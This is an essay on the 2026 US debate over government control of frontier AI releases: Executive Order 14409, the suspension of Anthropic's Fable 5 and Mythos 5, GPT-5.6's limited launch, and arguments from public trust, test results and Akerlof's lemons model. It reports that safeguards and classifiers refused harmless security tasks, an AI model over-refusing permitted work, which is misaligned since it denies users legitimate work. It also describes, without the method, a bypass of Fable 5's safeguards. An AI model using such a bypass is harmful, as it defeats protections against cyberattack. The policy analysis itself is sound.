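# Should Trust in AI and the Reliability of Models Decide Who May Use Frontier Models? The United States Debate

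## What trust, reliability and gatekeeping mean, and how Washington became a gatekeeper in 2026

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. Until 2026, the American companies that build them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decided for themselves when to release a new model and who could use it. Government scientists tested some models by agreement with the companies, but no official had stopped a release. In the spring and summer of 2026, President Donald Trump's administration took over part of that decision. It asked developers for early access to their most capable models, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks, and asked OpenAI to launch a model only to a short list of customers.

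Gatekeeping means a government's power to decide whether, when and to whom a developer releases a model. This power, or gate, can be formal, such as a licence requirement, or informal, such as a request that a company does not feel free to refuse. Washington used both kinds in June 2026.

Americans disagree about whether such a power should exist and what should guide it. Some want a gate because the public does not trust AI. Others want officials to ignore public feeling and look at test results. Opponents of any government gate think officials will use it badly, or will slow American companies while foreign ones catch up. Still others would accept a gate if a statute limits it and outsiders check how officials use it. All of them talk about trust and reliability, but they often mean different things by those words.

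### What the words mean

People in this debate use "trust" in three ways. Pollsters ask Americans whether they trust AI as a technology. Officials may trust or distrust a particular model or its maker, as when one complains that he cannot trust Anthropic. Critics who ask why anybody should trust a secret government review are questioning the body that controls release. People can hold these attitudes in any combination. Someone who fears AI may fear the White House at least as much, which gives her reason to want a gatekeeper but also to oppose the one on offer. A poll about trust in the technology therefore cannot settle who should control it.

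Trust here means a willingness to depend on a system or body without checking it each time. Parents trust a babysitter if they leave their child with her every Friday and do not phone home. Trustworthiness means the qualities that justify this dependence, whether or not anyone feels trust. A careful babysitter who knows what to do in a fire is trustworthy on her first evening, even if the parents phone every half hour. Trust is well placed when it is high where a system is reliable and low where it is not. For example, a driver might follow the satnav on the motorway, where it is reliable, and ignore it on farm tracks, where it is not.

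Reliance means acting on what a system produces, and an observer can see it. A commuter who distrusts the bus company still relies on the bus if he has no other way to get to his office. A person may tell a pollster that she distrusts chatbots and still use one every day at work, so figures on use are weak evidence about trust, and vice versa.

Reliability can mean two things. Task reliability is how consistently and predictably a model does what someone legitimately asks it to do, much as a reliable car starts every morning. It includes calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about seven times in ten. Safeguard reliability is how consistently a model's protections stop the uses they are meant to stop. A child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle is reliable in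 this sense if toddlers cannot open it. The cap also frustrates a grandparent with arthritis, and making it harder for the toddler to open usually makes it harder for the grandparent too.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause grave harm in the wrong hands. The most important one in the events of 2026 is finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit. This ability is not a defect in the model, since defenders want a model that finds flaws consistently so they can repair them. But the same consistency makes the model attractive to a hostile intelligence service. High task reliability can therefore be a reason to hold a model back, so a policy of allowing access to reliable models needs to specify which kind of reliability it means.

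### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

Trump came into office in January 2025 intending to free AI companies from government. On his first day he rescinded President Joe Biden's order asking developers to run safety evaluations and report on models with military uses. Fifteen months later his White House was preparing to vet new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The article attributed the speed of the change to a new class of models that are very good at finding security flaws. The first to cause panic was Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but considered too dangerous to offer to the general public.

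Mythos's skill at hacking alarmed officials. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a model that can find previously unknown vulnerabilities, some in open-source code that specialists had examined for decades, and combine them into a working attack without help. Anthropic coordinated the launch with national security agencies and at first gave Mythos to 12 partners, all American technology or financial firms whose systems support critical infrastructure. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders patch their software before attackers had comparable tools. About 40 more American software companies joined after consultation with the security agencies. At this stage Anthropic still drew up the list of participants, with advice from the government.

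By the time the White House was discussing an order, Axios judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos, and it expected Chinese developers to follow. Officials considered a formal review of every new model, but some favoured giving the government first access without the power to block a release. In the same weeks, the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main tester of frontier models. CAISI is an outside verifier, meaning a body independent of the developer that tests a model or audits the developer's safety claims, but it is not independent of the administration.

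Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Its third section, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a procedure, which works as follows:

- The agencies build a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and they fix the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
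- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines which models cross it. A developer can ask about a model that is still in development.
- The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
- The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

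The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The order is written for a staged launch, in which the government gets the model first, selected organisations next and everyone else later, and it sets no date for the last stage. News reports often shorten the rule to "30 days before release", which suggests a single public launch.

Developers take part voluntarily. Trump also included a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials can do under this section. Another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already hold under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used such an authority.

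The procedure classifies a model as "covered" based on its dangerous capability in one field, cybersecurity. It does not measure public trust, task reliability or safeguard reliability. The order uses the word "trusted" to describe customers but gives no criteria for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised that omission, as well as the NSA director's authority over both the standard and the verdict on each model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, raised the more practical concern that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to join, the agencies draw the criteria narrowly, or the review is too short to find the problem.

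### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday, June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with what the company called its strongest safeguards yet. Anthropic said that its own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat those safeguards before the launch. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards and opens up a wide range of forbidden uses at once. A person close to Anthropic also said the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, but no official confirmed this on the record in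 that report.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, were testing Fable 5 that week and found a way past some of its protections, which they reported to Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. According to the people who told Herrera and Nolan about the calls, Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

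On Friday the administration demanded that Anthropic repair the weakness or take the models off the market. Sources close to the company say it was given 90 minutes and no details. The formal letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick relied on a 2018 export-control statute, and lawyers dispute whether it reaches that far. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it had shut both models off for everyone by ten that evening.

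In the letter, the most official statement of the government's fear, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government did not publish the letter. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

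FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cited unnamed administration officials who said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If so, anyone who learned the technique could turn the public Fable 5 into something close to the restricted Mythos 5. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding, and said the government's dealings with the company had led to a lack of trust. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix a problem.

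That complaint concerned the maker, Anthropic, and relations were already poor after a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Some weeks before Fable's launch, the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to receive Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the Washington Post, report that the longer list damaged trust between the company and the security agencies, and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, Amazon's finding prompted the controls but may not have been their only cause. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the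 controls had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. Such a review might have tested the evidence.

Anthropic responded the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), arguing that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a finding, and predicted that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. It added that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, but said the directive had not followed such a process.

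Anthropic published its test results on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had given weaker models the same work described in Amazon's report, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same flaws as Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* also disclosed that in one case the model had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The company's first statement had left this out. Every model that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

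This is a strong reply to one version of the government's case. If attackers could get the same result from half a dozen other products, withdrawing Fable 5 took a tool from defenders and no capability from attackers. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Ma (2026) reported that the head of a cybersecurity company who had seen Amazon's research said it was not geared toward offensive purposes.

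But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of the model. The two sides disagree about whether more determined users could have used the same technique to draw out abilities that no weaker model has. The officials who spoke of "full" cyber abilities gave no public evidence, and Anthropic's denial rests on its own reading of Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer because a public share offering was on the way, and the officials had one too because they had just taken an unprecedented step. An outsider would need both Amazon's report and the government's analysis of it to decide between them.

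The only possible referee was CAISI, whose researchers, Anthropic wrote, had tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If taken at face value, the verdict is awkward for the administration, because CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls and its praise covered the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter. But only Anthropic has reported this verdict. Earlier in June, officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the executive order took effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. "Extraordinarily strong" is also ambiguous, since it could describe a measured failure rate or just a comparison with other companies' models, and those would support quite different decisions.

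The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and over 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. His public statement, quoted in FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models and described two weeks of work with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Lutnick was speaking of approving a model four weeks after Trump had disclaimed any licensing requirement. He did not explain what had changed about the risk. According to press accounts during the standoff, officials insisted on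 guardrails that nobody could bypass. Fable 5 came back with guardrails that Anthropic describes as imperfect, which suggests that the government accepted a lower standard, but it has not published that standard.

The visible change when Fable 5 returned was a new classifier, a small AI system that watches a conversation and blocks the model's answer when a request looks harmful. By Anthropic's own measurement, it stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic already knew about that technique and had trained the classifier against it, so the figure doesn't measure how often the safeguards succeed in general.

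The improvement inconvenienced ordinary users. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only clearly safe ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and the margin for Fable 5 was already wider than for any earlier model. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Outside security specialists, whose work most resembles what the safeguards are meant to block, triggered them far more often. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that Fable 5 refused even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post, and another security veteran triggered the safeguards by asking for secure code.

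The new classifier made this worse. It flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Fable 5 then passes them to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged the problem but gave no figure for it. The launch figure is a poor baseline because it counts every session in which the safeguards triggered, rightly or wrongly. Anthropic reported that a later model, Fable 5.1, wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5 had at launch, but that does not show how it compares with the stricter version that returned in July. Under government pressure, the company made one safeguard more reliable and the model less reliable for programmers, and nobody outside the company can say how much either changed.

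Both sides promised to handle the next case better. Anthropic offered the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different attacks it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy the technique is to find. If Anthropic's account is correct, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. Neither officials nor the company had an agreed scale of this kind in June.

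### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 made it harder to see the suspension as just another round in a quarrel between the administration and a company it disliked. On June 26, about two weeks after the suspension and the same day Mythos 5 returned to selected users, OpenAI announced that it had previewed its new models to the government. At the government's request, it would at first release them only to a "small group of trusted partners", whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quoted the announcement without naming the company. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) described GPT-5.6 as waiting for government approval.

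No letter or licence requirement appears in OpenAI's case. The company called the limit a "short-term step", which did prove temporary, and the best route to wider availability within weeks, while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". OpenAI described a request, whereas AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* referred to the US government's decision to restrict access. The difference may not have felt large to OpenAI two weeks after Anthropic had lost its best models in an evening. In the passages that Mayer Brown quotes, OpenAI mentioned no test that GPT-5.6 had failed or would have to pass.

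By mid-July the government's role had extended from model launches to which customers could have access. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) relayed a CNBC report that partners in Anthropic's Glasswing programme and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

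The framework Trump had ordered was supposed to turn these improvised dealings into a procedure. On August 3 a White House official announced that it had been ready by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that staff went through the text with invited companies on August 4 and that, according to three sources, the White House did not plan to release it. Companies without an invitation therefore could not learn what it contained.

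The public therefore knows the contents only through people who attended those meetings or heard about them. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they described a framework that covers only closed models, which developers keep on their own systems, and not open models, which anyone can download and run. A covered model is one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the text does not clearly define either phrase. During the review, the developer's model sits in a high-security environment where only certain employees may use it and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, so no single office is responsible. Companies also heard that they should submit models in nearly finished form. These outlines may have changed quickly, because a day later The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering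 whether to include open models.

The exclusion of open models limits what the gate can achieve. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 on Amazon's flaws, comes from a Chinese developer that the framework could not have held back even if it had covered open models. A gate that applies to closed American models can delay a dangerous capability only while those models are ahead of the rest.

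Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and said that the framework will keep changing. The order classifies the cyber benchmark but not the framework. The White House official who spoke to Axios did not claim otherwise, but said that unclassified material is not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the test, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". His distinction seems right. A developer or a foreign spy who knew the test questions could prepare a model to score below the threshold. It is much harder to see what either would gain from knowing which offices take part in a review or how a company appeals against the result.

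As of September 10, the White House had still not published the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models it covers, who has seen the text, and whether American companies may share their models with foreign governments.

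## The case for a gate because people do not trust AI

The federal government designed its gate in private, with comments from three AI companies. Some supporters of government control would have started with the public's views. They argue that when most people distrust a technology this powerful, that distrust is itself a reason for the government to control its release, in addition to any test results.

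In *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, asked Congress to authorise a body that could "certify, set rules, respond to incidents, and enforce standards". The leaders of the top American laboratories had just agreed in public that the industry should slow down, and Nguyen thought their voluntary promises were only a start. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen is harsher about the industry. Its *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It* collects polls to show that voters of both parties reject the idea that "industry promises alone should guide deployment".

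Supporters of this view tend to treat three arguments as one: that people at risk deserve a say, that oversight will persuade more people to use AI, and that buyers need help telling good models from bad. The arguments rest on different facts, so a reader could accept one and reject the other two.

### Those who bear the risk should have a say

Suppose a criminal uses a new model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital has to cancel a week of operations. The patients never bought the model, and they could not have avoided the danger by refusing to buy it, as they could with a car they thought unsafe. The developer chose to take the risk and earned the revenue, while the patients suffered part of the harm. According to the democratic argument, people in the patients' position should have a say, through an elected government, in whether anyone takes such a risk.

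The most demanding version comes from a 2025 statement by opponents of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The signatories wanted a ban on developing it until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Public support would still be required even if every scientist were satisfied. A ban on superintelligence goes much further than a delay for GPT-5.6, but the same reasoning could support either.

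A more modest version of the case is only that someone other than the developer should take part in the decision. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever builds or deploys a system should not be the sole judge of its safety. They add that outsiders can usually warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Lutnick's letter in June showed that an American commerce secretary can have a model suspended. But the people at risk had no more say in the suspension of Fable 5 than in its release.

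Supporters of the democratic argument can also point to the history of Trump's executive order. The White House had invited AI executives to watch him sign an earlier draft in late May. That draft gave the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI czar, David Sacks, lobbied against the draft overnight. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. The order he signed in June allowed 30 days. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it was "voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans". If Lennett's account is right, a few prominent men in the technology industry had more influence over the order than the people a cyberattack would hit.

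Many Americans are uneasy about AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But much of this unease concerns things that no release test addresses. Public Citizen's own collection includes a poll from March 2026 in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, and another in which 85% of registered voters worried about what chatbots do to children and teenagers. Nguyen mentions growing resistance to data centres. Testers can measure whether a model finds software flaws, but not, in 30 days, how many paralegals will lose their jobs over the next five years. Holding back a finished model also will not remove the data centres that people object to.

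Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who support oversight, warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a standards body would fail to win people's trust if it tested only for "what companies and security agencies fear" and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They want to reserve seats for public interest groups and protect funding for studies of AI's effects on people's rights. Testing could work for privacy, since a tester can check whether a model reveals personal data. It is less promising for jobs. A body that blocked a model for doing office work too well would be making employment policy, and Congress has better tools for that, such as unemployment insurance.

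The mismatch is only partial, because some of the distrust concerns catastrophe. Public Citizen also cites a poll in which 73% backed mandatory government approval before deployment. In November the group and three other nonprofits sued five AI companies to stop the development of systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Senators have also discussed a gate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a draft that would let the government block certain unsafe models and let the developer challenge the decision in federal court. The reported terms cover catastrophic risks, so even if Congress passes the bill, it will not address the concerns of voters who distrust AI because of their jobs.

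Majorities can also be wrong about the danger. Gilbert and Zandermann (2025), in *What the UK Thinks About AI*, give the example of Germany, which decided to close its nuclear power plants after the Fukushima disaster and ended up with higher electricity prices and more reliance on fossil fuels. They also think negative perceptions have kept the market for genetically modified crops small in many countries, even though those crops could help reduce hunger. In their own survey, 54% of British adults said they knew only a little about AI, and another 11% said they knew nothing about it or had never heard of it.

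A defender of the democratic argument can fairly reply that people do not need to understand neural networks to object when a company puts them at risk, just as patients do not need to understand pharmacology to refuse a drug. But a patient refuses a drug only for herself. A majority that keeps a model off the market makes that choice for everyone, including a hospital technician who wanted to use the model to find security flaws before a criminal did. Delay also harms people, and by the same reasoning they should have a say.

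Another problem with using distrust to justify the gate is that distrust can fall. If an advertising campaign persuaded most Americans to trust AI, the reason for the gate would weaken, even though the models would be just as dangerous as before. I think the democratic argument therefore gives much stronger support for the claim that developers should not decide alone than for holding back any particular model.

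### Oversight may pay for itself

The adoption argument is more favorable to the industry. Its proponents hold that AI could do a great deal of good but people will not use what they distrust, so credible oversight would increase use enough to justify the burden it imposes.

Nguyen makes this case in *Assuring Intelligence*, where he describes trust as "infrastructure" rather than a feeling. By this he means institutions such as inspectors, auditors and accident investigators. For example, a hospital board might be deciding whether to let an AI system sort emergency patients at night. The board does not know how often the system fails, its insurer cannot price the risk, and a regulator may later ask why the board approved it. The board may well refuse even if the system would save lives. If an independent body tests such systems and records their failures, the insurer can price the risk and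 the board can defend its decision.

Nguyen's favourite precedent is aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently, and a separate scheme lets aviation staff report near misses with some protection. He says American airlines opposed reporting requirements, but their safety record later gave them an advantage over competitors, and foreign carriers adopted American standards because insurers and partners wanted them. His example of a system without assurance is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that managed people's email and calendars and spread quickly in January 2026. Within days, researchers found serious vulnerabilities and more than 230 malicious packages in its official registry of add-ons. Companies have since banned it, and Nguyen takes this as evidence that "unassured systems hit adoption ceilings".

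The difficulty for this case is that many people use AI despite distrusting it. In Gilbert and Zandermann's survey of 3,727 British adults for the Tony Blair Institute, lack of trust in AI content was the most common barrier to use, named by 38%. Yet more than half had used a generative AI tool in the previous year, less than three years after ChatGPT came out. In an American poll that Public Citizen cites, 66% said AI development needs to slow down and 76% said people need to keep up with it. A worker may start using a chatbot she doesn't trust because she fears that colleagues who use one will overtake her.

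The 38% figure is also weaker support than it looks. It does not show how many of those people would start using AI if a government body approved it. Their complaint, that they distrusted the content, is also about task reliability, and a gate that measures hacking ability would not address it.

Growth in casual use does not refute Nguyen's argument about high-stakes purchases, since a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe seems to have little in common with a hospital board. But his evidence is thin. It is mostly the OpenClaw bans, historical analogies, and requests from executives at the Council on Foreign Relations' own meetings for assurances they could show to boards, regulators and clients. Those executives might still buy without assurances if their competitors did. Nobody in this debate has estimated how many sales developers lose through distrust, so the claim that oversight pays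 for itself remains a plausible guess.

Even if the guess is right, it does not necessarily justify a gate. Most of what Nguyen recommends in *Assuring Intelligence* needs no power to stop a release: audits by accounting firms, better monitoring tools, common standards for tests, and a voluntary store of incident reports that he wants to keep apart from enforcement agencies. His later proposal for a body that enforces standards goes further. Neither proposal resembles the framework that the White House adopted in August. A review cannot reassure a hospital board that has never seen its standards or results, and Nguyen himself complains that the framework's secrecy makes it hard for companies, Congress, allies and the public to judge how rigorous or fair it is.

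### Buyers cannot tell good models from bad

According to the information argument, it is sensible for people to distrust AI when they know little about it. Nguyen remarks that most organisations buying frontier AI understand less about how a model behaves than about their office furniture supply chains. If so, some will pay for models that don't meet their needs, and others will reject models that would have.

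The standard economic account of how this can damage a market is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). It uses the example of second-hand cars, where the owner knows whether the car is a lemon (a bad car) and the buyer does not. Since buyers cannot tell the difference, good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them, and most of the cars left for sale are lemons.

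The same thing could happen with AI models. Suppose half the models on sale are dependable, and each is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to supply. The other half are undependable, and each is worth 20 to a buyer and costs 10 to supply. If buyers could tell them apart, both kinds would sell, dependable models for between 70 and 100 and undependable ones for between 10 and 20. The buyer and supplier would share a gain of 30 on each dependable model and 10 on each undependable one.

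Now suppose buyers cannot tell dependable models from undependable ones. A model is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20, so a buyer will offer at most the average, 60. A dependable model costs 70 to supply, so its suppliers leave the market. Buyers soon realise that only undependable models remain, and the price drops to 20 or less. The gain of 30 on each dependable model is lost, even though buyers wanted those models and suppliers could have sold them at a profit.

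A credible certificate solves the problem if it costs less than 30. The buyer values a certified model at 100, so if the certificate costs 20, the good supplier spends 90 in total and can still make a profit. If the certificate costs 35, the supplier would have to charge at least 105, which is more than the buyer would pay.

Akerlof showed that a market can disappear entirely when quality varies continuously. Suppose owners value their cars at anything from 0 to 2, spread evenly, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. At any price p up to 2, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth p/2 to its owner and three-quarters of p to a buyer, so buyers will not pay p. Lowering the price does not help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then refuse to sell. No car sells at any price, even though every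 car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- The supplier knows the quality of the product and the buyer cannot discover it before paying, whether by trying it or by asking around.
- No supplier can offer a convincing guarantee or build up a reputation.
- Bad products are common enough. In the example with AI models, if at least five in eight were dependable, buyers would offer 70 or more and the good supplier would stay.
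- The certifier can tell good products from bad. If certification costs 10, every supplier applies, and the certifier wrongly passes more than a third of the undependable models, a certified model is worth less than 80 on average and the good supplier leaves again.

The market for frontier models fits the first two assumptions poorly. Customers can try a model cheaply and switch to another, and a few well-known companies sell to the same customers month after month. Akerlof lists brand names and guarantees among the ways markets cope with uncertain quality. Anthropic said that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, which suggests that good suppliers have not abandoned the market. The developer may not know the quality either. Anthropic learned of the gap in Fable 5's safeguards from Amazon. The argument is more convincing for defects that a customer would rarely notice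 in ordinary use, such as a failure once in ten thousand cases or a safeguard that only a skilled attacker can bypass.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how buyers behave when some AI systems are "lemons", or low-quality products. They gave 330 people 30 small tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and paid them for correct answers. For each task, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Some participants knew nothing about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label, which was only partly reliable because a third of the lemons also had high scores.

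Participants who saw the labels picked lemons much less often, and they earned more when three or six of the ten systems were lemons, though not clearly more when nine were. But the labels did not make people use AI more. A smaller group in the condition with nine lemons had full information and could identify the good system with certainty. They used AI more than people with no information did, but handed over only 57.7% of the tasks and earned about a fifth less than they would have by handing over all of them. This supports the information argument but raises a problem for the adoption argument, since better information mainly improved people's choice of system.

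In Akerlof's account, buyers become cautious when lemons are common, and their caution drives out good suppliers. Participants without labels, by contrast, were not cautious enough and kept using AI even when nearly every system was bad. Real buyers who behaved this way would keep paying for bad AI systems, which is a different harm from the one Akerlof described. The experiment had fixed prices, stakes of about ten cents an answer and no real suppliers, so it cannot show whether good developers would leave the market.

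Even if the lemons problem is real, it calls for a certificate rather than a gate. In the worked example, an undependable model costs 10 and is worth 20 to a buyer who knows it is undependable, perhaps because he only wants help drafting jokes for a wedding speech. A certificate lets that sale go ahead at a low price, whereas a ban prevents it. To justify a ban, a supporter has to show that the model endangers people other than the buyer, and the case then rests on the democratic argument instead of the lemons problem.

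The certifier in the example need not be a government either. A private laboratory would do just as well if buyers believed it, but they might not. Nguyen and colleagues compare developers who pay their own evaluators to the banks and other issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that sceptics already object to METR, a nonprofit evaluator that Anthropic has suggested as an outside reviewer, because of its financial and personal ties to the company. Public funding would remove one conflict of interest, but buyers would still need to trust a government certifier.

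Akerlof warned that institutions that arise to solve the quality problem tend to be large and can lead to "concentrations of power". If hospitals and banks would buy only models with one particular badge, the organisation that awards it, public or private, could keep a new competitor out of those markets almost as effectively as a ban.

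## The case for deciding on test results rather than on trust

A buyer who believes a worthless certificate may be worse off than one who has no certificate and stays on guard. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has similarly argued that more trust is better only if it goes to people and institutions that deserve it. Her argument was not about AI, but it supports people who want officials to ignore the polls and look at what a model does in tests.

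### O'Neill on well-placed trust

O'Neill gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2002, when many people in Britain complained of a crisis of trust in politicians, doctors and businesses. In the first lecture, she asked what evidence people need to place their trust well. Someone with proof that a bridge will hold doesn't need to trust the engineer. But proofs and guarantees are rarely complete, so people have to depend on others they cannot fully check and who sometimes let them down.

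O'Neill doubted that more inspection, the usual remedy for distrust, could replace trust, because someone has to check the inspectors, and someone else has to check the checkers. "At some point we just have to trust," she said. In a later Gresham College lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she added that years of auditing had produced a lot of mistrust. She still thought a good audit was worth having because it can reveal whether someone is trustworthy, which gives others a reason to trust that person or not.

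On this view, an audit succeeds if it makes people trust a bad product less, while an advertising campaign that makes them trust it more does harm, even though polls then show higher trust. The accuracy labels in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues did well by this standard because they steered people away from bad AI systems, although they didn't make people use AI more.

Two simple rules show what this implies for a gate. Officials release a model under a trust rule if most people trust it, and under a test rule if it does its work reliably in tests. The table covers the case where the tests are accurate and, for now, leaves out deliberate misuse.

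| | The model is reliable | The model is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Most people trust it | Both rules release it. Only the people who meet one of its rare failures suffer. | The trust rule releases it and the test rule holds it back. Under the trust rule, users suffer, and so do other people affected by its mistakes. |
| Most people distrust it | The trust rule holds it back and the test rule releases it. Under the trust rule, people lose a tool that would have helped them. | Both rules hold it back. People who knew its faults and had a harmless use for it lose out. |

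One of the trust rule's two mistakes is easier to notice than the other. If a trusted but unreliable model gives a patient the wrong dose, the patient or his family may find out and complain. If officials hold back a distrusted model that would have caught a dosing error, nobody knows which patient it would have saved. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to hold back distrusted models, however well they perform.

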